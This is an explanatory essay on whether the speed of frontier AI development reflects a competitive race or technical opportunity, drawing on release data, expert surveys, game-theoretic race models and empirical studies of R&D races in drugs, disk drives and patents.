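# Is Fast AI Development a Race or a Response to Technical Opportunity?

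## Two explanations for the same speed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and firms such as DeepSeek in China. Their models learn from huge collections of text, images and computer code, and people use them to write, program, do research and carry out other tasks. The developers release new models often and spend very large sums on the computers that train them. They also do safety work before a release, such as testing whether a model would help someone break into a computer network, which takes time and staff.

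The lead among these models now changes hands quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report in The Decoder on the same data, counts 17 changes of lead after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

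The usual explanation is rivalry. Each developer fears that another will get ahead, so it hurries and perhaps skimps on testing. Another explanation is that the research works and the products sell, so even a developer with no rivals might spend heavily and release often. Both can be partly true, but only the first implies that development would slow if the rivals went away.

### Racing and technical opportunity

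A developer is racing if a close or advancing rival makes it move faster, or do less safety work, than it would with the same technology and no such rival. Suppose a developer is about to release a model in March, and imagine that its staff, chips and knowledge stayed the same but its nearest competitor were three years behind. If it would then wait until June, or run tests it had dropped, it is racing. If it would still release in March after the same tests, it is not racing, however many rivals it has.

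Technical opportunity is the return that research and investment yield given the state of knowledge, regardless of who else is competing. Suppose developers know a method that reliably turns more computing power into better models, and customers pay for better models. Then even a developer with no rivals has good reason to hurry, because an unreleased model earns nothing and the developer's own next model may soon make it obsolete. A developer's delay cost is what it loses by waiting even if it has no rivals.

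The two causes are hard to separate, partly because a rival's success also shows what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, yet the release showed that the approach could work at scale. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek may have hurried because OpenAI was ahead, but it may also have acted because it now knew the effort would be worthwhile, a reason that would have held even if OpenAI had closed down the day after the launch. Since the definition of racing holds technology fixed, knowledge gained from a rival counts as opportunity.

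Developers also act on beliefs about their rivals that may be wrong. The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get there first. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that they were mistaken, and that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. They were still racing by the definition above, because their belief about a rival changed what they did. Testing whether a developer is racing therefore means asking what it would do if it believed its rivals were far behind.

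### What release dates, spending and talk can show

The common indicators of an AI race have a problem with construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. Ranking restaurants by the length of their lines has the same problem. A long line may mean that the food is good, but it may also mean that the kitchen is slow or that the restaurant has only eight tables. Counting the people more carefully will not show which explanation is correct.

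Gaps between releases can be short even if developers ignore one another. If five developers each release a model every six months on independent schedules, a new model appears about every five weeks. If each new model is slightly better than the last, the lead also changes every five weeks. GPT-4 led for a long time and later models have led only briefly, which shows that more developers are now close to the front. Racing requires this, but it could also happen without any developer changing its plans because of the others.

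Technical progress can also shorten the gaps between releases directly. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, remarked in June 2026 that even limited AI self-improvement should make a developer ship more often, and that this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not elsewhere. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, an online analysis written to check this, counted 13 major releases by Anthropic and 11 by OpenAI from early 2023 to mid-2026, against eight by Google and seven by Meta. These counts fit Mollick's explanation and a race between Anthropic and OpenAI equally well.

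Release dates also change for reasons unrelated to rivals or research. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026. It identifies 68 cases in which a company launched a model late in Europe or withheld it there, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. These delays are measured from the American launch, so they are weak evidence about why that launch happened when it did. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a developer can split one large improvement into three launches. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a version of its data prepared specifically to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

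Rising investment is just as ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. That growth began years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so today's rivalry is probably not its only cause, though earlier rivalries may have had the same effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during the surge in 2023. Companies would buy chips at this rate if they feared falling behind, but also if each chip earned more than it cost.

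Talk of a race is weaker evidence than it might seem. The people talking ought to know why they are in a hurry, but they also benefit from describing it as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have invoked China to win contracts and loosen rules. In one example, first reported by the New Yorker, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data-center construction to looser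 copyright rules on training data.

None of this proves that the speakers are insincere, and Transformer acknowledges that some of them are true believers. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can also start one, because each country's investment alarms the other, which then invests more. Developers are racing only if the talk puts real pressure on them, and Arbel and Tokson add that it may instead give them an excuse for neglecting safety.

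### The dispute over the label "arms race"

Some experts reject the term "arms race" altogether. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. A country that adopts a new technology and modernizes its forces does not qualify, even if it has a competitor in mind. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth above 10 percent. Military AI spending fell well short, at an estimated $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the US defense budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" instead.

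Scharre's argument is sound for armies, but it explains little about why OpenAI or Google hurry. As he says, most AI investment is private, and most of it has nothing to do with weapons. Wallace's point that fast growth proves nothing until we know what caused it does apply to these companies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputes a different claim, that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. In a 2025 paper on race rhetoric, he called that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does think U.S. companies are racing, as he argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led attempt would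 need.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Two of them wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they did not think a race to AGI was under way.

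These doubts concern governments more than companies, and the doubters still see dangers in competition. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time available for safety research and draw money away from it. Scharre worries that the mere perception of a race will lead armies to cut corners on testing. Other specialists rank competition among the worst dangers of AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organizations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. With practical safeguards in place, they put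 five risks above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not among them.

### Going faster and giving up safety

The experts were rating a bundle, however. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as rapid development in an AI "race" that makes unsafe releases more likely. That joins two outcomes which can come apart, and developers can combine speed and safety in four ways:

- Faster, with safety intact. A developer hires more testers and lets them examine early versions of a model during training. The release comes sooner, and the tests give as much assurance as before, meaning as much justified confidence that the model is safe.
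- Faster, with less safety. The V-22 Osprey is an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.
- Slow, with less safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.
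- Slower, with safety intact or improved. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, only to selected organizations. Everyone else had to wait.

Both aircraft come from Scharre's article, and the Osprey is the stronger evidence that cut corners are not always a sign of racing. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no competitor's aircraft was about to enter service first. The F-35 shows that a slow project can also be careless. So evidence that rivals make developers faster does not establish that rivals make them less careful, and a developer that skips tests may have been in a hurry for reasons other than competition.

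### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a developer would test each finished model for six months if it had no rivals, but tests for only two months because a rival is close behind. Its rivals are in the same position. They would all vote for a binding rule requiring six months of testing, because each would keep its place and get the testing it would have chosen anyway. Without the rule, any developer that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry's position in these terms, and reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" stops any single developer from slowing down.

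Now suppose the developer would test for only two months even if it had no rivals, because four more months of lost sales would cost it more than the extra tests are worth. The same six-month rule would then cost every developer four months of sales. Each would want the rule repealed even if all the others obeyed it, so the industry would lobby against it and enforcement would have to be stronger. The rule would also need a different justification, most obviously harm to outsiders. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the patients suffer harm that the developer doesn't have to pay for. This justification holds even if there is only one developer.

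An agreement also has to include the rivals that matter. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that a deal between the United States and China is necessary to control the competition among American companies. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is among those companies, American law could do much to control their competition without a deal with China.

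Both causes may well contribute. Suppose a developer would test for four months if it had no rivals, but tests for only two because a rival is close behind, and the danger to outsiders would justify six. An agreement among the developers could move them from two months to four without leaving any of them much worse off. A government would have to impose the last two months, because the developers would lose by them.

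## What formal models predict

Whether a developer is racing depends on how long it would test if it had no rivals, and nobody can observe that directly. A small mathematical model shows that testing times alone are weak evidence of this. The model's numbers are hypothetical.

### How long a developer should test

The developer tests a finished model for m weeks and gains assurance Q, which runs from 0 to 1. The first weeks find the obvious problems and later weeks add less:

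Q(m) = 1 − exp(−m/τ)

The constant τ (tau) measures how slow testing is. If τ is 4, four weeks of testing give assurance of 0.63 and eight weeks give 0.86.

A fully assured release is worth V, and a less assured one is worth proportionally less, since faults cost the developer customers. Waiting has a price too. Each week the developer loses a share r of the value, which is its delay cost, and runs a chance h of pre-emption, which means losing the prize because a rival gets there first. It therefore expects to earn:

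V · Q(m) · exp(−(r + h)m)

Another week of testing pays as long as assurance grows by a larger percentage than r + h takes away, so the developer should stop when Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + h. Putting in the formula for Q turns this into exp(m/τ) = 1 + 1/(τ(r + h)), and taking logarithms gives the best testing time:

m* = τ · ln(1 + 1/(τ(r + h)))

Assurance at that moment equals 1/(1 + τ(r + h)).

| Developer | τ | r | h | Weeks of testing | Assurance |
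|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, cheap delay | 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 13.0 | 0.96 |
| Close rival, cheap delay | 4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| No rival, costly delay | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| No rival, cheap delay, faster tools | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 6.3 | 0.985 |

A close rival or a costly delay can each cut testing from 13 weeks to five, because only the sum r + h enters the formula. Someone who knew τ and had a perfect record of testing times could calculate r + h, but not how much of it came from rivals (h). To work that out, they would need an event that changed h but not r, such as a rival's failed training run.

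Faster tools halve testing time and slightly raise assurance, so shorter testing is not necessarily worse. When a developer with faster tools also has a close rival (h = 0.09), testing falls to 3.1 weeks and assurance is 0.87. That is less testing but higher assurance than for the racing developer with slow tools.

The size of the prize, V, doesn't affect the best testing time, because doubling V doubles the earnings from every possible testing time. A trillion-dollar market therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to cut tests short. It can do so indirectly by attracting rivals, who raise h, as in a model of scientific competition by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein.

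The model's most important omission is harm to outsiders, so even 13 weeks may be too short from the public's point of view. The model also assumes that testing starts when training ends, though a developer can test early versions during training. It treats h as fixed, but real rivals watch one another and respond.

### Rivals who give up safety to win

Economists describe such responses with a reaction function, a rule for how one developer's choices change with its rivals' choices or positions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of an AI race that many later ones cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ (mu), then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works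 with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The constant μ describes the technology. If it is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

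In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level. But lowering safety also adds x to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all cases when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

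With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many competitors. If μ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

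Information also adds to the danger, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety. The model therefore makes the testable prediction that a developer will become more careful as it pulls ahead.

Later work suggests that information can also reduce risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) describes research in which a team that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, so accurate information would make it safer. In other research, a team that learns it is far behind stops competing for the prize, which lowers the risk.

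In the 2013 model, a team with no rivals would always choose full safety, because it wins whatever it does and loses nothing by waiting (r is zero, in the terms of the testing model). Rivalry causes all the lost safety, but only because the model includes no other reason to hurry. The model explains how a race could erode safety, though it isn't evidence that a race is why a real developer skips a test. Even with rivalry, safety doesn't always fall, since two bitter enemies take full precautions if skipping them gains too little.

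### How much of the speed comes from rivals

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) combines a delay cost and a rival in one model. Two firms each develop an AI system whose quality improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and better systems do less harm. In the main example, the first firm to release takes 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when quality has reached 91 percent of its maximum. This time comes from the same formula as m* with h set to zero. Someone who also counted the harm to outsiders would wait until 2.64. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, when quality has reached only 32 percent of its maximum.

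Rivalry seems to cause nearly all of the problem, but that depends on the weight given to harm. If harm counts for ten times as much, the best date for society moves from 2.64 to about 3.29, and even a firm with no rival acts far too early.

Qi draws seven predictions from the model:

- Major launches cluster in time.
- Gaps between launches shrink as more firms reach the front.
- Firms release earlier in markets where customers rarely switch.
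- A firm with a large improvement waits longer, while a firm with a small one hurries.
- Where there are fewer competitors, development takes longer and the released models are better.
- Patient firms are more likely to make voluntary safety commitments, which break down when being first is worth more.
- Where the law requires a waiting period between announcement and release, firms announce earlier and release worse models.

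Some of these predictions are more useful than others for detecting a race. Gaps can shrink without firms reacting to one another. The predictions about customers who rarely switch and about the size of an improvement are more informative, because a firm with no rivals would have no reason for the predicted behavior. The last prediction doesn't follow from the equations. A waiting period reduces the leader's and the follower's earnings in the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to announce early.

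In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much each cause contributes to developers' speed. The model follows three developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers take 18 months. If arriving early gave them no advantage over one another, they would take 55 months. Under a common rule that maximized their joint earnings, they would take 69 months. The difference between 55 and 69 months arises because each developer ignores the catastrophe risk that falls on the others.

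Gan's method largely guarantees that rivalry appears to be by far the largest cause in these figures, as Gan acknowledges. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research. Gan then set competition at the strength that would make them do so. On the paper's scale of accumulated risk, such developers accept another month of delay only if it lowers the risk by 8.3 percent. Losses from delay and disregard for the risk to others explain 0.75 of that 8.3, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to competition.

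But Gan sets the delay cost at 0.25 percent a month, an ordinary interest rate that does not include lost sales. At 2.5 percent a month, the same formula would leave only about 0.75 for competition. The data fit both versions equally well, just as r and h were interchangeable in the testing model.

The order in which one removes the causes also matters. In Gan's main example, the common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. Ending the competition for the prize achieves 91 percent of that cut if it comes first, but only 39 percent if developers already take full account of the risk their own research creates. The two causes strengthen each other, so neither has a fixed share of the result. It makes more sense to ask how much would change without one of them than what percentage of the speed is due to racing.

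### Warnings that rivals distrust or exploit

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers would slow down together if one of them found signs of danger and warned the others. In the model, two developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each fears losing its place in the race, so it demands so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its old state after conditions have changed.

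Distrust makes the problem worse because a rival may suspect that a developer is exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Sharing only the most alarming evidence confirms that suspicion. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, which probably means that it has a similar AI model and the developer's lead is small. But in the 2013 formal model with public capabilities, the leader takes the least care when its lead is small.

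Even a safety warning that everyone believes can increase risk. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. The proof contains no technical instructions, but dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival infers that the developer may be ahead and sometimes speeds up. Developers with the most to lose from this are more likely to keep quiet. Paying them to report produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the developer's only reward for warning is that others fix the danger, because it would then warn only when the fix reduced risk by more than the rival's haste added.

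Ding's setup suggests a good test for racing. If a rival speeds up after a warning that contains no information about how to build a better model, it isn't responding to a new technical opportunity. Real warnings rarely meet this condition. For example, when Anthropic issued its warning about Claude Mythos in April 2026, it also published the model's benchmark results.

### Why launches cluster

Qi's equations predict that one firm will release early and its rival will wait, even though launches that come close together look like a sign of racing and Qi counts a burst of them in November 2025 as confirmation of the model. If one firm releases at time 0.38, its rival earns about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment, because the two split the market. The rival earns about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, because a much better AI model makes up for a smaller share. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole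 found the same pattern in 1985, in the two-firm model that Qi adapts.

Pre-emption can produce clusters of launches when there are at least three firms. Suppose coming second is much better than coming third. The two firms left after the first launch will hurry to be second, and one may launch so soon that the first firm would have the market to itself for only a short time. If that brief lead isn't worth releasing an even less finished product, the first two launches happen together.

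A common shock is an event, such as a new technique or chip, that changes every developer's best choice at once. It has the same effect without any rivalry. If five developers receive a faster chip in January and each needs six months to train a model on it, all five will release new models in the summer even if none of them knows the others exist.

Developers also learn from one another. Ding mentions that OpenAI, by its own account, began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. As with DeepSeek's R1, the timing is consistent with either fear of a rival or new knowledge of what was possible.

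Some clusters of launches are coincidences. If five developers each release twice a year on unrelated dates, about one launch in seven will be followed by another developer's within a week.

Developers' internal schedules would help to distinguish these causes. A developer that pre-empts a rival launches ahead of schedule and probably skips some tests. A developer responding to a common shock should launch after about the same interval however close its rivals are. Learning from a rival's launch takes time, so a developer that needs months to train a model can't have built it in response to a launch a week earlier, though it may have rushed the release of one that was almost finished.

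### Racing when speed does not pay

Developers may also be wrong about what speed will bring them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes people who are racing from a situation that rewards racing. If chess champions play fiercely but all the prizes are for checkers, she writes, they are not at a chess tournament in the sense that matters. She also describes cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

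Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race as an excuse. They say winning justifies imposing grave risks on others, and that rivals will never agree to slow down. Both claims hold only if speed serves the racers. In an earlier essay in Time, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person thinks of sprinting because Bob might sprint, and less carefully. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond.

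A developer that makes this mistake is still racing, since it would slow down if its rivals disappeared. Grace's argument is about whether a better understanding of the stakes could lead developers to slow down, and it leaves open whether rivals cause the speed. Developers can also be mistaken about their rivals, as the Manhattan Project's physicists were. *Are you really in a race?* describes how the United States hurried to build long-range missiles between 1957 and 1962, although the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up its own. The Americans were right that a lead in missiles mattered, but they mistakenly thought the Soviet Union had one.

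*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, models Grace's point as a game in which two sides can each build superintelligent AI or pause. Winning has value W, a disaster has value −D, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q. If the other side pauses, building yields (1 − q)W − qD and pausing yields 0, so building is better only if q is below W/(W + D). When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. If q is below the threshold, each side builds regardless of what the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At higher values of q, each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

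But in a stag hunt, a side that expects the other to build should still build. Tan (2025) bases the strongest formal reply to Grace on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it. If the rival will deploy its AI anyway, a side therefore faces the same harm whether or not it deploys too, and only the prize affects its choice. Making the disaster larger deters no one and widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which developers deploy although they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

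Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that the rival keeps going. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions and reaches a different conclusion about high risk. In its model, two firms earn profits as they go and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome (among strategies that depend only on the current state) is for both firms to race. When it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing at all times no longer is. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in front, and the rival then controls the danger to its own profits and has reason to slow down. The disagreement with Tan is therefore about whether a developer would keep going at full speed once it was alone in the lead.

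At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable. The same two firms with the same technology can then develop it quickly or slowly, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information about capabilities is usually dangerous. Their teams choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish cheating.

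Grace concedes a simpler reply. She wrote in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. For them W is large, while much of D may fall on strangers, at least for harms short of human extinction. At the same level of risk, a developer's owners could therefore gain from hurrying even when the public would be better off if it paused. This reply is more convincing than Tan's for ordinary commercial competition because it does not depend on a winner taking everything or a rival never stopping.

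### Observations that could separate the explanations

The table shows the results to expect when either racing or technical opportunity is the only reason for a developer's speed. If both contribute, the results should fall in between. A developer whose rivals disappeared would then slow down, but would still move faster than one with neither reason to hurry.

| Observation | If developers are racing | If they are responding to technical opportunity |
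|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival falls far behind and nothing else changes | Tests get longer or releases slow down | No change |
| More developers reach the front with the same technology | Each one releases earlier or tests less | Each keeps its own schedule, though launches become more frequent overall |
| A developer tests for less time than before | Assurance falls, unless tools have also improved | Assurance falls if delay has become costlier, but holds or rises if tools have improved |
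| The prize grows and no new rivals appear | Testing time stays the same | Testing time stays the same |
| Several launches come close together | Developers move dates forward and drop planned tests as a rival's launch approaches | Dates follow a shared chip or technique, and planned tests go ahead |
| A rival proves that a method works, then leaves the market | Developers lose their reason to hurry | Developers still adopt the method quickly |
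| A rival issues a credible warning with no technical details | Some developers speed up | Developers keep their pace or become more careful |
| A government proposes longer tests for every developer | Developers support the rule if it is binding on all of them | Developers oppose the rule even if it is binding on all of them |

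## Research spending in drugs, disk drives and computer chips

Long before there were AI developers, economists looked for research races in industries with better records. The simplest test is whether a firm spends more on research when its rivals do. Suppose one drug company doubles its research on high blood pressure and three competitors do the same within a year. The competitors may be afraid of losing the market, but all four companies may also have read the same journal article showing that a new kind of drug was likely to work.

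### Firms that move together

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously, so someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell by watching which one moves the other, or whether something else moves both. Members of a group may likewise act alike because they influence one another, as a reaction function describes, or because they face the same conditions, which a common shock changes for everyone.

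A simplified version of the model in Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows why more data of the same kind don't help. Suppose all the firms in a field face the same technical opportunity, z. Each spends γz (gamma times z) on research because of that opportunity, plus a share β (beta) of whatever the average firm spends. The average firm's spending, s, is then:

s = βs + γz, which gives s = γz/(1 − β)

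If firms ignore one another (β = 0) and γ is 2, they spend 2z. If each firm adds half of average spending (β = 0.5) and γ is 1, they also spend 2z. Spending records would look identical in both cases, however long they ran, but in the second case the firms would spend half as much if they stopped responding to one another.

One solution is to compare firms in the same field whose opportunities differ, perhaps because one has better laboratories. A firm with one more unit of opportunity than another firm in its field spends γ more. If every firm in the field gets one more unit, average spending rises by γ/(1 − β), because each firm also responds to the others. A researcher who measured the first effect as 1 and the second as 2 could conclude that β is 0.5. But this works only if the researcher can measure every opportunity the firms share. A breakthrough missing from the data would raise the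 whole field's spending and look just like rivalry.

Manski also proves that researchers can't work out from people's behavior alone which group those people are responding to. Someone with only the release dates of AI models couldn't tell whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, to DeepSeek or to nobody. Manski lists randomized experiments and people's own statements about their reasons as two other sources of evidence. But nobody can assign rivals to drug companies at random, and executives have reasons to be less than candid. Economists who study real industries have therefore mostly looked for more detailed records of behavior.

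### Drug research and rivals' spending

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses unusually good records, internal data from ten large drug companies on individual research programs over more than 17 years. Each company's total research budget would have been much less useful, because it combines many programs with different competitors. If a company sped up its work on heart drugs because of one rival and cut back on antibiotics because of another, its total spending might not change.

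The drug industry was a good place to look for a race because it depends heavily on research and people often cited it as a prime example of racing. In the simplest models of such a race, the first firm to make a discovery gets the whole prize. The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and much of their research spending is wasted.

Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between different firms' spending on comparable programs, and it didn't hold up once they accounted for technological opportunity. Changes in spending weren't correlated across firms, and neither was a measure of "news" meant to pick up departures from a firm's usual course. A program's spending depended much more on its own past spending and on which company ran it than on rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson suspect that changing course is expensive. For example, a laboratory can't easily hire chemists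 when a rival makes an announcement and dismiss them a year later.

This result is more convincing than a strong correlation would have been, because shared opportunities missing from the data push firms' spending up together and tend to create false signs of a race. Controlling for opportunity can hide a real reaction, for example if a researcher measures opportunity by counting patents that rivals obtained by spending more. But the correlation was very weak even before Cockburn and Henderson added their controls, so the controls could have hidden little.

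Cockburn and Henderson also found that firms' own research was more productive when their rivals' research was going well. In a winner-take-all race, it would be less productive, because a rival's discovery leaves less for everyone else to find. Cockburn and Henderson attribute their finding to spillovers, meaning knowledge that passes from one firm to another. Their paper *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* also concluded that spillovers between firms may raise productivity substantially.

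The reflection problem makes this second finding harder to interpret than the first. If a university laboratory discovers how a disease works, every company studying that disease may become more productive, even if the companies learn nothing from one another. But the distinction matters little for the question of racing, because new knowledge is a technical opportunity whether it comes from a university or a competitor.

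Cockburn and Henderson warn that their results don't rule out strategic behavior, because theory allows rivals to respond to one another in many ways. If half the firms spend $10 million more when a rival expands, and the other half give up and spend $10 million less, every firm is responding to its rivals but the average response is zero. Or if every firm always spends 20 percent more than it would without rivals, all of them are racing, but no firm's spending rises or falls with another's.

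Firms also can't respond to spending they don't know about. Cockburn and Henderson needed the companies' cooperation to see budgets for individual programs, and competitors probably had only a rough idea of them. The study is therefore good evidence against a race in which firms match one another's budgets, but much weaker evidence against steady pressure from having rivals.

The study is also limited to drug discovery, the search for promising drugs. It leaves out development, when companies test those drugs on patients, and Cockburn and Henderson caution that competition may work differently at that stage. A company in a hurry would be tempted to skimp on safety testing during development, so the study can't show whether rivals make companies less careful.

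### Falling behind and finishing together

A firm may care more about whether it is behind its rivals than about what they spend. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested this in the disk-drive industry, where manufacturers competed to store more data in the same space. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. This held after Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

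The pattern fits a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum. Suppose the leader earns $60 million a year from the best drive on the market and a follower earns $10 million from an older one. A better drive would earn $100 million a year for whichever firm makes it. The leader would gain only $40 million, because the new drive would replace its current one, while the follower would gain $90 million. The leader has more reason to hurry if it expects the follower to succeed soon, because the leader would then lose much of its $60 million anyway.

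Followers might innovate more simply because matching an existing drive is easier than inventing a better one, or because a firm that has just launched the best drive is between products. But Lerner found that the pattern was weaker where strategic interaction mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own use. Those firms can also copy and also have product cycles, so these explanations probably don't account for the whole pattern.

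Lerner's result is compatible with Cockburn and Henderson's, since a firm can respond to being behind without matching its rivals' budgets. But even if followers innovate faster than leaders, that doesn't show that either would be slower without rivals. A leader that moves slowly because it already sells the best drive might move just as slowly if it were a monopolist.

Races should also sometimes produce close finishes. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone, and Bell got it. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for modern cases. The US patent office usually keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply to patent the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. The examiner later rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier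 application.

Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million examiners' documents for these rejections. They counted two patents as a race if the applications arrived within 18 months of each other. By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was highest in computers, at 15.7 percent, and lowest in biotechnology, at 4.9 percent.

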